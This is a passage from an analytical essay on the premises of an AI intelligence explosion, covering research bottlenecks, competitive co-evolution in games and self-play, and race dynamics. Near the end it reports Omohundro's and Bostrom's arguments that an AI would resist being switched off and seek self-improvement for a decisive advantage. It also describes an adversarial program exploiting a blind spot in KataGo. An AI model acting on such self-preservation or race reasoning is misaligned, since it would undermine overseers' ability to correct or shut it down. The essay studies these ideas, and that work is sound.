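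That result applies to the long run, and the limit can still be high. If compute counted for a tenth of research effort instead of half, the limit at σ = 0.5 would be 10 times the original output. Progress at ten times today's rate would be dramatic even if it never sped up further.

### Computing for experiments

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded between 2014 and 2024, as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The more easily companies could swap one for the other, the more their computing per employee should have grown. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, they put σ at 2.58, which would make computing and labour substitutes.

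A different model, in which researchers need trials close to the size of the company's largest models and not just computing in general, reversed the result. Because those models kept growing, the price of such a trial rose faster than researchers' pay, yet companies kept paying for trials. The estimate of σ in this model was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra trials.

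Neither figure is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. As a result, the number of full-size trials never changed in their data. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI that final training runs took only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and experiments took the rest. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing in another way, their first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the boundary.

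The usual reply is that better researchers need fewer or smaller experiments. If a trial at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many trials. Whitfill and Wu include this factor in their model, but a fixed factor only raises the limit on progress. To remove the limit, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small trials. More efficient algorithms do not help by themselves, because they raise the effective compute for experiments and for the final model by the same proportion, so the number of full-size trials stays the same.

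Companies could settle much of this by giving teams random amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. Since that is expensive, Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Training runs may be a bottleneck too. The standard estimate is that better algorithms made language models about 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of this gain. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same result. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, the changes they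 tested made the small model only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced.

The gap widened with scale. To reach a stricter target, which takes more computing, the LSTM needed 29 times as much as the transformer. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues credit a 352-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to early transformers. A better balance between model size and data added another 3.7-fold gain, which also grows with scale. Everything else they counted added only a 2.6-fold gain. Measured logarithmically, the two changes that depend on scale therefore make up 88 per cent of the total gain.

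This supports Chan and colleagues' suspicion that some of the progress credited to research depended on larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals training compute (T) multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithm quality (A). If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A from 100 to a million adds nothing until the laboratory has more chips.

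Large training runs may also be necessary to discover good algorithms. An idea that helps only at scale looks mediocre in a small experiment, and Gundlach and colleagues note that it could even look harmful. This makes small experiments a poorer substitute for large ones.

The largest networks they trained had fewer than 30 million weights, so their figures for 2023 are extrapolations and depend on how well they tuned the LSTM. They did not test changes in data, and their study ends before the recent gains from reinforcement learning. Cunningham and colleagues still consider it conclusive that past progress favoured large scale.

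They offer an explanation that counts less against the loop. Companies were buying more chips every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that used them well and little reason to look for ones that worked on small machines. AI researchers confined to a fixed stock of chips might look for the second kind, as university laboratories already do to some extent, but nobody knows how much they would find.

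Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) mostly defends the possibility of a rapid explosion, but it suggests that algorithms might improve half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve the return to research, lowering Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models from 1.89 to about 0.95, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

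### Judgement

It may be hard to tell in advance whether AI can choose its own research questions. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop held by a Georgetown University research centre, arranges research tasks as a ladder. Software engineering is at the bottom, followed by running experiments, proposing experiments and, at the top, setting the direction of research. The report found existing tests for the two lower rungs but none for the two upper ones. A laboratory could therefore automate most of its work before anyone learned whether AI could do the rest.

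The evidence is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2025), who found that AI-generated research ideas rated highly compared with human ones, and Trehan and Chopra (2026), who found weaknesses in both judgement and execution. These findings are compatible because an idea can impress a reader and still fail when someone tries it.

Testing more ideas to make up for poor judgement uses more compute, which may be scarce. A laboratory could instead train AI on examples of good judgement. Forethought points out that there is plenty of data on coding but much less showing good research taste, so companies might have to record their researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job.

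### Data

Whether data limits the loop depends partly on how much data contributed to past progress. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, attributes most of the measured gains to better data, though he saw signs that new network designs and optimisers were starting to contribute more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran experiments to compare the gains from newer model designs with the gains from newer data. The designs ranged from GPT-2 (2019) to a recent open model, and the data from a small collection of web pages to the much larger and better-filtered collections available by 2025. Data accounted for most of the improvement, but they call it naive to conclude that work on models mattered much less.

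Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress may come from better data and a few algorithms that depend on scale. It warns that estimates of the rate of progress could change nearly tenfold under different assumptions. If most progress came from better data, an automated laboratory would have to keep finding better data to maintain the pace.

Forethought does not expect a shortage of data to be the obstacle. Greater efficiency means getting the same result from less data as well as less compute, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. Forethought takes two other problems more seriously.

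Training data could hold the loop back in two ways. First, companies have improved their data by filtering out bad text and paying experts to demonstrate difficult work, which brings the data closer to the best that people can do. Beyond that level there are no human examples to collect, so AI would have to make its own. Second, AI learned current methods from millions of human-written explanations, programs and tutorials. If it invents a replacement for the transformer, no such library will exist for the new method, and AI may understand it less well than the transformer.

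Forethought expects both problems to slow the loop without preventing acceleration, because they make every step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive steps would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months. If each takes 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, and progress still accelerates. But if the slowdown compounds, so that the steps take 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4 times as long, each takes about 18 months and progress no longer accelerates.

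Companies can already produce better-than-human data when a program can check the answers. AI also helps make practice material for other models. One company employee told the Georgetown workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have built alone. But such environments are useful only if they teach the model something it does not already know.

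### Slow and costly results

Even with enough chips and data, some research has to happen in sequence. If each of ten experiments takes a week and depends on the result of the one before, the series takes at least ten weeks, however many researchers there are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* is about limits of this kind, which the simplest models of the loop leave out.

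A laboratory could avoid the wait by starting all the possible follow-ups at once. If each result points to one of two next experiments, covering every path through ten steps takes 1,023 experiments instead of ten. This saves nine weeks but uses about a hundred times as much compute. It is worthwhile only when each experiment needs little compute, and such experiments hold research back least.

Work that takes a lot of resources to check has a similar effect. Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare AI research to picking apples, where each AI system can reach only so high. Many agents quickly make the improvements that are easy to find and test, which are the low apples. Adding more agents of the same ability then achieves little, a pattern that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has seen in one training problem. A better system, however, would make improvements that no number of the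 old ones could.

### Cheaper researchers and better ones

Tadepalli's October 2026 paper addresses this difference between number and ability, starting from the objection that no number of first-year students adds up to one outstanding researcher. It divides AI progress into efficiency, the amount of work AI does per unit of compute on the research tasks it can already perform, and capability, the share of research tasks it can perform at all. The tasks are complements, so neglecting some of them holds back research as a whole.

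Let α be the share of tasks that AI can do, X the amount of AI labour and L the number of human researchers. With an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, research output R is given by

1/R = α²/X + (1 − α)²/L

If there isn't enough AI labour to cover all the tasks AI can do, people return to some of them and R is L + X. In the table, L is 1, so people working alone would produce an output of 1.

| AI labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
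|---|---|---|
| Equal to the human staff | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times the human staff | 3.6 | 11 |
| 100 times the human staff | 4.0 | 55 |

In the left-hand column, a hundredfold increase in AI labour only doubles output, because people still have to do half of the tasks. Along the top row, greater capability brings no gain, because the same amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks. Output rises steeply only when AI labour and capability both increase. The tasks left to people then limit output less than one might expect. With 90 per cent of tasks automated, output can reach at most 100 times what people could produce alone, since they can all concentrate on the remaining tenth.

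A self-sustaining acceleration therefore needs returns above 1 for both efficiency and capability. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. For the capability estimate, he starts with the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli credits 46 per cent of the growth to software and the rest to compute. He calculates from the spread of lengths in METR's set of tasks that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. A human share of 40 per cent would fall to 16 per cent after one doubling and about 6 per cent after two.

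Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the simulations only draw inputs from the range of published estimates. He has more confidence in the finding that efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of cases. This suggests that the supply of AI labour is more likely to hold the loop back than the range of tasks AI can do.

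That conclusion depends on assuming that longer tasks are harder. Choosing a research direction may be difficult for reasons that have little to do with how long it takes, and METR's 96 tasks are a narrow sample of what researchers do. The model also leaves out computing for experiments. On the other hand, it doesn't allow for AI with far better judgement than any person, which could make each experiment more useful.

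### Chips, factories and revenue

Most of these bottlenecks are worse because the calculations hold the stock of chips fixed, though AI could help to increase it. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) add two wider loops to the software loop, one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build the factories and produce more chips. The percentages in the table are their own judgements and ignore obstacles such as regulation and war.

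| Loop | Main delay in each round | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% |
| Software and chip technology | Many months to produce the new chips in quantity | About 75% |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | Years to build a factory | About 90% |

The chances rise because each wider loop adds another source of growth. Computing per dollar, like the number of transistors on a chip, has historically had a return to research of about 5, far above most estimates for software. In factories, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and chip plants, and any improvement in the robots raises the return above 1, unless raw materials become much harder to obtain.

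But the wider loops are slow. Suppose each round doubled AI's resources. If a round took three months, resources would grow 16-fold in a year. If it took a year, which is about how long Davidson and colleagues think it would take to make as many chips as already exist, resources would only double. If it took three years, they would grow by 26 per cent a year. AI could shorten these delays but not eliminate them, because concrete has to set and machines have to be delivered.

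The wider loops would probably also start later than the software loop, because software work is entirely virtual and AI companies can study how their own employees do it. Improving chips requires physical experiments, and specialists at other companies pass much of the knowledge to one another. Chip production would also need advanced robots. These loops therefore make it less likely that a shortage of compute would hold AI back permanently, but they do little to support the claim that an explosion would take only months.

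AI can also improve through a financial loop, in which a better model earns more revenue and that revenue pays for the chips and data to train a still better one. Cunningham and colleagues note that this loop is already running and could produce acceleration even without better algorithms, since more training compute raises capability by itself. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors still pay for most of their spending. Investment based on hopes of future earnings comes from outside the loop, so the growth it funds is not self-sustaining until the companies' own income can replace it.

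The size of the economy is another limit. Spending that started at 0.1 per cent of world output and tripled every year would exceed today's entire output in a little over six years. Local opposition can become a limit sooner. According to The Economist, it ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

These loops can also combine. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which discoveries in one field help research in others and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined effect outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, even if no single loop is strong enough alone. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and only 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. However, full automation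 of software research assumes that AI has already overcome the problem of judgement. If there are bottlenecks, the result holds only if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough.

### From AI research to other work

The transfer premise is that gains in AI research carry over to other abilities. The loop can run without this transfer. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capability, useful for improving algorithms, from broad capability, useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into the loop. Efficiency could therefore double faster and faster while each doubling added less and less to broad capability. The total gain in broad capability could then stay small however quickly the doublings came, as in Chalmers's series of halving gains.

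The acceleration could stay narrow because AI improves fastest at tasks that a program can check. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to reach well beyond AI research, into mathematics and much of software, while progress stays slow in messier fields. A company whose models write excellent chip routines may still have no automatic way to tell whether those models give good business advice.

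Toner and colleagues trace the disagreement about transfer to two questions. The first is how much data AI needs to learn an unfamiliar job. If it needs a lot, companies will have to collect examples from one industry after another. The second is how much a field depends on real-world trial and error, where AI has to wait for results. Simulations and automated laboratories might shorten that wait, but nobody knows in how many fields they will work.

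Forethought answers the first question by distinguishing a trained network from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess is poor at Go, but the program AlphaZero used one learning method to master both. The transformer was designed for text and now also handles images and sound. If an automated laboratory found a method that let AI learn as much from each example as a person does, AI could learn most jobs from a few months of ordinary data.

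This is a good reason to expect more transfer than the record of individual models suggests. But it assumes that the loop discovers such a method, and agents have so far struggled to produce breakthroughs of that sort. Researchers can at least measure progress towards one inside a data centre, by fixing the amount of data and testing how much a model learns. The second question remains, because learning quickly from results cannot make a clinical trial finish sooner.

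The Georgetown workshop brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society in July 2025, before the research loops of 2026. They broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and deserves preparation, but not on how likely it is. Toner and colleagues describe four ways in which automation might proceed:

- **Explosion.** AI takes over more and more tasks, and the resulting speed-up soon overcomes each remaining obstacle.
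- **Fizzle.** AI takes over the tasks, but research yields too little to keep capability rising.
- **Fixed bottleneck.** AI speeds up some tasks, and the tasks it cannot do set the overall pace.
- **Expanding work.** As AI takes over old tasks, further progress requires new kinds of work that only people can do.

Participants with strong views mostly expected AI either to advance rapidly to far beyond human ability or to advance more slowly and level off short of it in important areas. Toner and colleagues doubt that new evidence will easily change these participants' minds. When AI struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, sceptics could blame a basic lack of general intelligence, while others could blame poor software tools that someone would soon fix. When AI automates another task, those who expect an explosion can count it as a step towards automating the rest, while sceptics can reply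 that the task was one of the easy ones.

If companies kept finding new work for human researchers as AI took over their old work, that would support the view that research work expands as AI does more of it. If models needed less and less data to learn unfamiliar jobs as AI did more of the research, that would weaken the claim that the gains will stay inside AI companies.

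## Competition between systems that evolve together

The pressure premise is that competition and threats keep the self-improvement loop running. Competition would do this because a system has to keep improving if its opponents do. A system that passes a fixed test, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine's set of programming problems, has little left to learn from it. Competition could solve this problem because opponents that learn can keep getting harder to beat.

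### The Red Queen

In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen described an odd pattern in the fossil record. Within a group of related species, as Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen’s “A New Evolutionary Law” (1973)*, explains, a species' chance of extinction seemed not to depend on how long it had already existed. If that chance is q per million years, a group of N₀ species shrinks over time t to

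N(t) = N₀e^(−qt)

When q is 0.1, half the species die out in about seven million years, and half of the rest die out in the next seven million. Modern mammal species are as likely to die out as their ancestors were 200 million years ago. If evolution had simply made mammals better at surviving, their risk of extinction should have fallen.

Van Valen's explanation was that each species' environment consists largely of other species, which also adapt. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice she must run as fast as she can just to stay where she is. In *Running with the Red Queen*, Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014) describe a zero-sum game in which species keep evolving but their average fitness relative to one another stays the same. They note that the fossil evidence for constant extinction is disputed, though studies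 of living species support the mechanism.

A system can improve enough to keep up with a rival without becoming better in general. If cheetahs and gazelles both become 10 per cent faster, the cheetahs catch about as many gazelles as before, and neither species becomes any better at resisting disease. Similarly, two chess programs that each gain 100 Elo points a year still win half their games against each other, while their odds against a program that never changes go from even to ten to one in four years. One therefore has to test rivals against fixed opponents to see whether they have improved, and on other tasks to see whether the improvement is general.

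Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species* (1979), described how evolutionary arms races escalate. An adaptation in predators changes what helps their prey survive, the prey adapt in turn, and the cycle repeats. Selection can be stronger on one side. Rabbits, for example, are under more pressure to be fast than foxes are, because a rabbit that loses a chase dies while the fox only misses a meal. They also listed possible outcomes of a race. One side may drive the other extinct or reach its own optimum, both may settle at an optimum, as flowers and bees may have done, or the two may cycle forever.

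The drawbacks of adaptations often determine how far the escalation goes. Brockhurst and colleagues describe an experiment with a bacterium and a virus that infects it. At first the bacteria became more resistant and the viruses more infectious. The drawbacks of resistance then built up until the bacteria could no longer respond in the same way. Both sides kept changing which strains they could resist or infect, but neither became stronger overall. In nutrient-poor soil, where resistance is a greater disadvantage to the bacteria, the same pair did not escalate at all. Continuous change may itself be unusual. Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013), in *Reining in the Red Queen*, studied a simple evolutionary game with three species and found that all three kept adapting in only a very small minority of possible outcomes.

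### Competition and human intelligence

According to the anthropologist Mark Flinn, Richard Alexander proposed in 1989 and 1990 that an arms race produced the human mind, as competition among people became a runaway process. *Runaway Social Selection in Human Evolution* describes the favoured trait as "social cleverness", which includes language, social skills and the ability to build coalitions. When people's main rivals are other people, each gain in cleverness makes life more demanding for everyone else and so favours further gains.

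Flinn, David Geary and Carol Ward developed this account in *Ecological dominance, social competition, and coalitionary arms races* (2005), partly to explain why only the human lineage evolved such high intelligence. Geary summarized their answer in innovations-report's *Human Brains Evolved For Social Competition*, saying that once our ancestors had gained control of other species, the competing interests of other people became the main obstacle to surviving and reproducing.

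The account explains why cleverness would be an advantage, but a brain also uses a great deal of energy. *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) presents a mathematical model that includes this energy use. In the model, a female divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain gives her skills, which she uses to obtain more energy by overcoming four kinds of challenge. González-Forero and Gardner varied the mix of challenges to find which mix produced adults with human-sized brains and bodies.

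| Challenge | Example | Share in the best-fitting mix | Effect on brain size of a larger share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person against nature | Finding food alone | 60% | Larger |
| Partners against nature | Foraging together | 30% | Smaller |
| Group against group | Two pairs competing for food | 10% | Usually smaller |
| Person against person | Outwitting a rival | About 0% | Larger or smaller, depending on the returns to skill |

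The percentages give the share of each challenge in the lives of these simulated people, not how much each challenge contributed to brain size. Cooperation makes up 30 per cent of the mix but reduces brain size, because a person can rely on a partner's skills instead of using energy to grow a larger brain. Competition between individuals could enlarge the brain, but the bodies that came with it were too small.

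Some mixes with a fair amount of group conflict and substantial cooperation started arms races in brain size, but these did not produce stable large brains. Opponents with large brains made energy so hard to obtain that individuals did better to reproduce early than to grow their brains further. Brain size then cycled or collapsed. *Sizing up human brain evolution* (McElreath, 2018) gives the general reason. A rival's gain in skill can cancel one's own, so competition brings diminishing returns, whereas finding food does not get harder in response.

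The model also bears on the returns premise, because human-sized brains and bodies evolved in it only when additional skill kept bringing large benefits as people learned more. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may have sustained these benefits by giving young people a growing stock of knowledge to learn from. On this account, human brains grew because the returns to learning fell slowly, and culture rather than rivalry kept them from falling faster.

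McElreath points out that the model does not represent culture directly and that some predictions depend on details such as how skill translates into reproductive success. In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) compared a later version of the model with fossils. It reached roughly the right adult brain sizes for six human species, but sometimes by unlikely routes. The simulated brain of *Homo habilis* swung between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before settling, and *Homo heidelbergensis* reached its full brain size much too early.

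The later version also assumes that everyone of a given age has the same chance of surviving. It therefore cannot represent a contest in which cleverer people kill their rivals or escape being killed, which might be an important part of an arms race. Brain size in this version grows as a by-product of selection for fertility.

Comparisons between living species give mixed results. In *Why big brains?*, Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021) found that diet and other ecological factors were consistently associated with brain size in primates, along with some evidence of a link to social life. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* reports that the distance primates travel each day, a rough measure of how hard it is to find food, had a clear effect on every brain measure. Population density, a rough measure of social complexity, had about as much effect on one of the two regions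 and less on the other brain measures.

Social competition may well have contributed to human intelligence, but the evidence does not show that it was the main cause. Brain size tripled over about four million years, and González-Forero and Gómez-Robles note that it has fallen somewhat in the past ten thousand years, so it did not undergo runaway growth.

### Hillis's sorting networks

A computer scientist can run simulated evolution with and without rivals, which nobody can do with human evolution. Hillis (1990) did this with sorting networks in *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*. A sorting network is a fixed series of comparisons, each between the numbers at two positions in a list, which are swapped if they are in the wrong order. The aim is to sort every possible list with as few comparisons as possible. For lists of 16 numbers, the best human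 design needed 65 comparisons in 1962 and 60 by 1969.

Hillis started with 65,536 sorting networks and scored each by the share of test lists it sorted correctly. The better half reproduced, with some mutation and mixing of their parts, for up to 5,000 generations. The best network needed 65 comparisons. Hillis thought it was no better because the population settled on decent networks that no small change would improve, and because most of the tests soon became too easy to separate good networks from mediocre ones.

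He then added a second population, which he called parasites. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test lists, and its score was the number of lists that the network at the same location failed to sort. If many networks shared a flaw, parasites that exposed it multiplied, and the networks had to change. Since the parasites concentrated on weaknesses, a few tests per generation were enough, which saved computing time. The best network now needed 61 comparisons.

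This is good evidence that a changing opponent can improve a search, but poor evidence about open-ended progress, because Hillis's encoding did not allow fewer than 60 comparisons, and he gave every network the 32 opening comparisons that most of the best human designs shared. The networks improved, but they could only sort lists of 16 numbers, and the process that produced them did not improve. Mutation and selection worked the same way in the last generation as in the first, so there was no reason for gains to accelerate.

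### Self-play in games

A system can also train by playing against copies of itself. This method, called self-play, keeps the opponent at about the system's own level. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way in 2017, starting from random moves. Its neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search program used both to look ahead and find better moves. The network then trained to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winner of each game, and the improved network made the next search stronger.

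After three days and nearly five million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Its progress fed back into its training, because a better player produced better games to learn from, but its rating still rose steeply at first and then flattened. Later in 2017, AlphaZero used the same method to learn chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go, each from scratch, and overtook the chess program Stockfish after about four hours.

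In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, simulated hiders and seekers moved around an area with boxes and ramps that they could push and lock in place. The hiders scored when no seeker could see any of them, and the seekers scored when they could see at least one hider. Whenever one side found a new strategy, the other had to find a way to counter it.

| New strategy | Games played by then | Games since the previous strategy |
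|---|---|---|
| Hiders build shelters from boxes | 25 million | |
| Seekers climb in over ramps | 100 million | 75 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps away | 110 million | 10 million |
| Seekers ride on top of boxes to get over the walls | 380 million | 270 million |

The hiders finally learned to lock every box before building, the last strategy OpenAI reported. These discoveries came in leaps, as the stronger version of the argument implies, but not faster and faster. The time between them depended on how hard the next idea was to find by trial and error. Locking away the ramps was an easy reply, while riding on a box exploited a quirk of the simulated physics and took 27 times as many games. Some of the learning carried over to other tasks. OpenAI tested the players on five that involved memory or handling objects, and those trained in hide-and-seek did better than newly built players on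 three.

### Language models that set their own problems

A language model has no natural opponent in mathematics or programming, but it can set problems for itself. *Absolute Zero* (2025) uses one model both to write small programming tasks and to solve them. Each task involves a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out the missing one from the other two. Running the code reliably checks the model's answer.

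The reward for setting a task is 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, except that the reward is zero if every attempt fails. A task that the model solves once in eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875, while one that it solves seven times in eight gets 0.125. As the solver improves, the reward for old tasks falls toward zero, so the model has to write harder ones to keep its reward high.

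Two models with seven billion weights trained only on their own coding tasks, yet their average scores on mathematics tests rose by about 11 and 15 points. But even with a supply of suitable problems, the smallest model in the experiment, with three billion weights, levelled off while larger ones were still improving.

R-Zero (2025) starts with two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that match it, the Challenger's main reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, which is highest when half the answers match. A model with four billion weights gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests and 7.5 on tests of general reasoning.

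R-Zero has no equivalent of running the code to check an answer, so it treats the Solver's most common answer as correct. As the Challenger made the questions harder, as intended, the share of these answers that were actually right fell from 79 per cent in the first round to 63 per cent in the third.

Later systems try to tie the competition to a reliable standard. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives R-Zero's Challenger a few human examples and trains the Solver on both human and synthetic problems. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies a similar loop to questions that need a search engine, so that documents from outside the model support the answers. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that evolves with the other two roles. In all of these designs, competition produces hard questions easily, but it is difficult to find a reliable way to mark the answers.

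### Digital Red Queen

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs that fight one another in Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share the memory of a simulated computer. A program can copy itself, search for its opponents, or overwrite their code with an instruction that makes them crash. The last program running wins.

As a baseline, Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate Core War program against each of 294 human-designed ones. In each of 1,000 steps, the model GPT-4.1 mini altered an existing program, and the new version survived if it fought better than others of its type. Together, the specialists beat or tied with 96 per cent of the human programs. But each was adapted to a single opponent, and on average could beat or tie with only 28 per cent.

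The Digital Red Queen method replaces the fixed opponent with a growing list of past champions. In each round, the model evolves a program to defeat all of them, and the new champion joins the list. Kumar and colleagues ran this from 96 starting points and tested the champions against 317 human-written programs that were not used in the evolution. Champions from later rounds beat or tied with more of these programs. One program shown in the paper defeats 80 per cent of them. Competition therefore produced general skill within the game, which the specialists lacked.

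The champions' behaviour changed less with each round, though, and champions from separate runs became more alike. Part of the slowdown comes from the design, because each added opponent changes the task less than the one before. The second opponent makes up half the competition, but the tenth makes up only 10% of it. Kumar and colleagues fitted logarithmic curves to the trend, which means that each doubling of the number of rounds brings about the same amount of change.

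The programs that GPT-4.1 mini wrote for Core War improved, but the model's own weights stayed the same throughout. A larger model did not help much in preliminary trials, so it is unclear how much a model better at programming would have improved the results.

### How co-evolution fails

Rivals can keep beating each other without getting better. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player can keep winning rounds by always choosing the move that beats the opponent's last one. Kumar and colleagues found many similar cycles among programs, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, when each new program had to defeat only the latest champion. Training against up to ten past champions reduced the number of cycles by 77 per cent, because it added a memory of earlier opponents that a simple race between two rivals lacks.

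A contest can also become too one-sided to drive improvement. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) calls this disengagement and studies it partly with sorting networks like Hillis's. If the parasites find tests that every network fails, all the networks score zero, and selection cannot favor the better ones. The paper proposes rewarding parasites for being moderately harmful instead of as harmful as possible. Absolute Zero's rule has the same effect, since an unsolvable task earns no reward.

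The most worrying failure is a blind spot that both sides share. KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing itself and became much better than any person. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program specifically to find KataGo's weaknesses, and it won more than 97 per cent of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. Human amateurs could beat this new program. It won against KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones, and KataGo did not detect that the ring was in danger until it was too late. A human player then learned the trick and used it to beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games.

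Millions of games of self-play had not corrected this weakness, because KataGo's opponents were copies of KataGo and had not learned to exploit it. A different kind of opponent exposed it, despite being a weaker player. Training against the known attack helped, but researchers later found new attacks that beat the strengthened versions. KataGo's case supports part of Salvaggio's complaint about loops made of copies. If AI systems proposed research ideas and copies of the same model reviewed them, the reviewers might well miss the same mistakes.

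### Harder problems and rising returns

A rival that evolves alongside a learner keeps supplying problems of about the right difficulty. This prevents the stagnation that occurs when tests become too easy, but acceleration depends on how long the learner takes to solve each new problem. If the first problem takes a month and every later one needs 50 per cent more training than the last, ten problems take more than nine years. If solving each problem also doubles the learner's training speed, each problem takes 25 per cent less time than the one before, and any number of them can be solved within four months. The rival is the same in both cases, so the acceleration comes entirely from the learner's faster training.

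The experiments mostly resemble the first case. Hillis's networks did not improve the way networks evolved, and the programs in Core War did not improve the model that wrote them. Absolute Zero changes the model's weights but not the rule for learning from its answers. AlphaGo Zero came closest to the second case, because a stronger player produced better training games, but its progress still flattened within days.

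Competition between AI systems would raise the returns to research only if the systems competed at AI research itself and the winner's discoveries made the next generation of competitors better researchers. Claude Code and Codex competed at AI research in the Prime Intellect contest, but neither agent learned from its own discoveries. Such a contest would also need a quick way to decide the winner. A game of Go produces a winner within hours, however strong the players are, but comparing two designs for a large model may require full training runs, which competition does not shorten.

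## External threats and races between developers

Threats could keep a self-improvement loop running in two ways. An AI system might improve itself because greater capability would help it survive and reach its goals. Or companies and governments might run the loop because they fear a rival that is running its own. These claims need separate evidence, because the first is about the motives of future machines and the second is about how organisations behave today.

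### Omohundro's drives

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an influential case that AI systems would try to improve themselves. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) uses "drive" to mean a tendency that a system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk on that paper, explains the idea with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Making its algorithms more efficient would improve its play for the rest of its existence, so few other actions serve its goal as well. The robot also has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it would then play no more chess. A mistaken change to its goal would last too, so it has a reason to study itself carefully before changing anything.

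In this account, threats push a system towards rational behaviour. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste resources travelling in circles, and a rival who notices can profit from this. Markets and natural selection penalise such mistakes only when competitors already exploit them. Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI would search its own design for every weakness, including those no competitor had found, so even possible rivals would be enough to push it towards rational behaviour.

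In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) generalized this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims help with such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. An AI whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to survive even if it does not value its own existence.

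Bostrom is more cautious about claiming that AI systems will seek to improve themselves. Intelligence takes time, effort and computing power to acquire, and an agent with reliable expert advice may need little of its own. The sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock. Bostrom sees a very strong reason for self-improvement in one special case, when an agent has nearly unlimited goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence, with a decisive advantage over everyone else. His argument therefore implies a strong drive to self-improve in such a race, but not in every AI system.

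### Whether AI systems have such goals

All these arguments depend on the AI system having a goal that lasts long enough for self-improvement to help achieve it. An AI system with a task due in an hour gains nothing from a redesign that takes a week.

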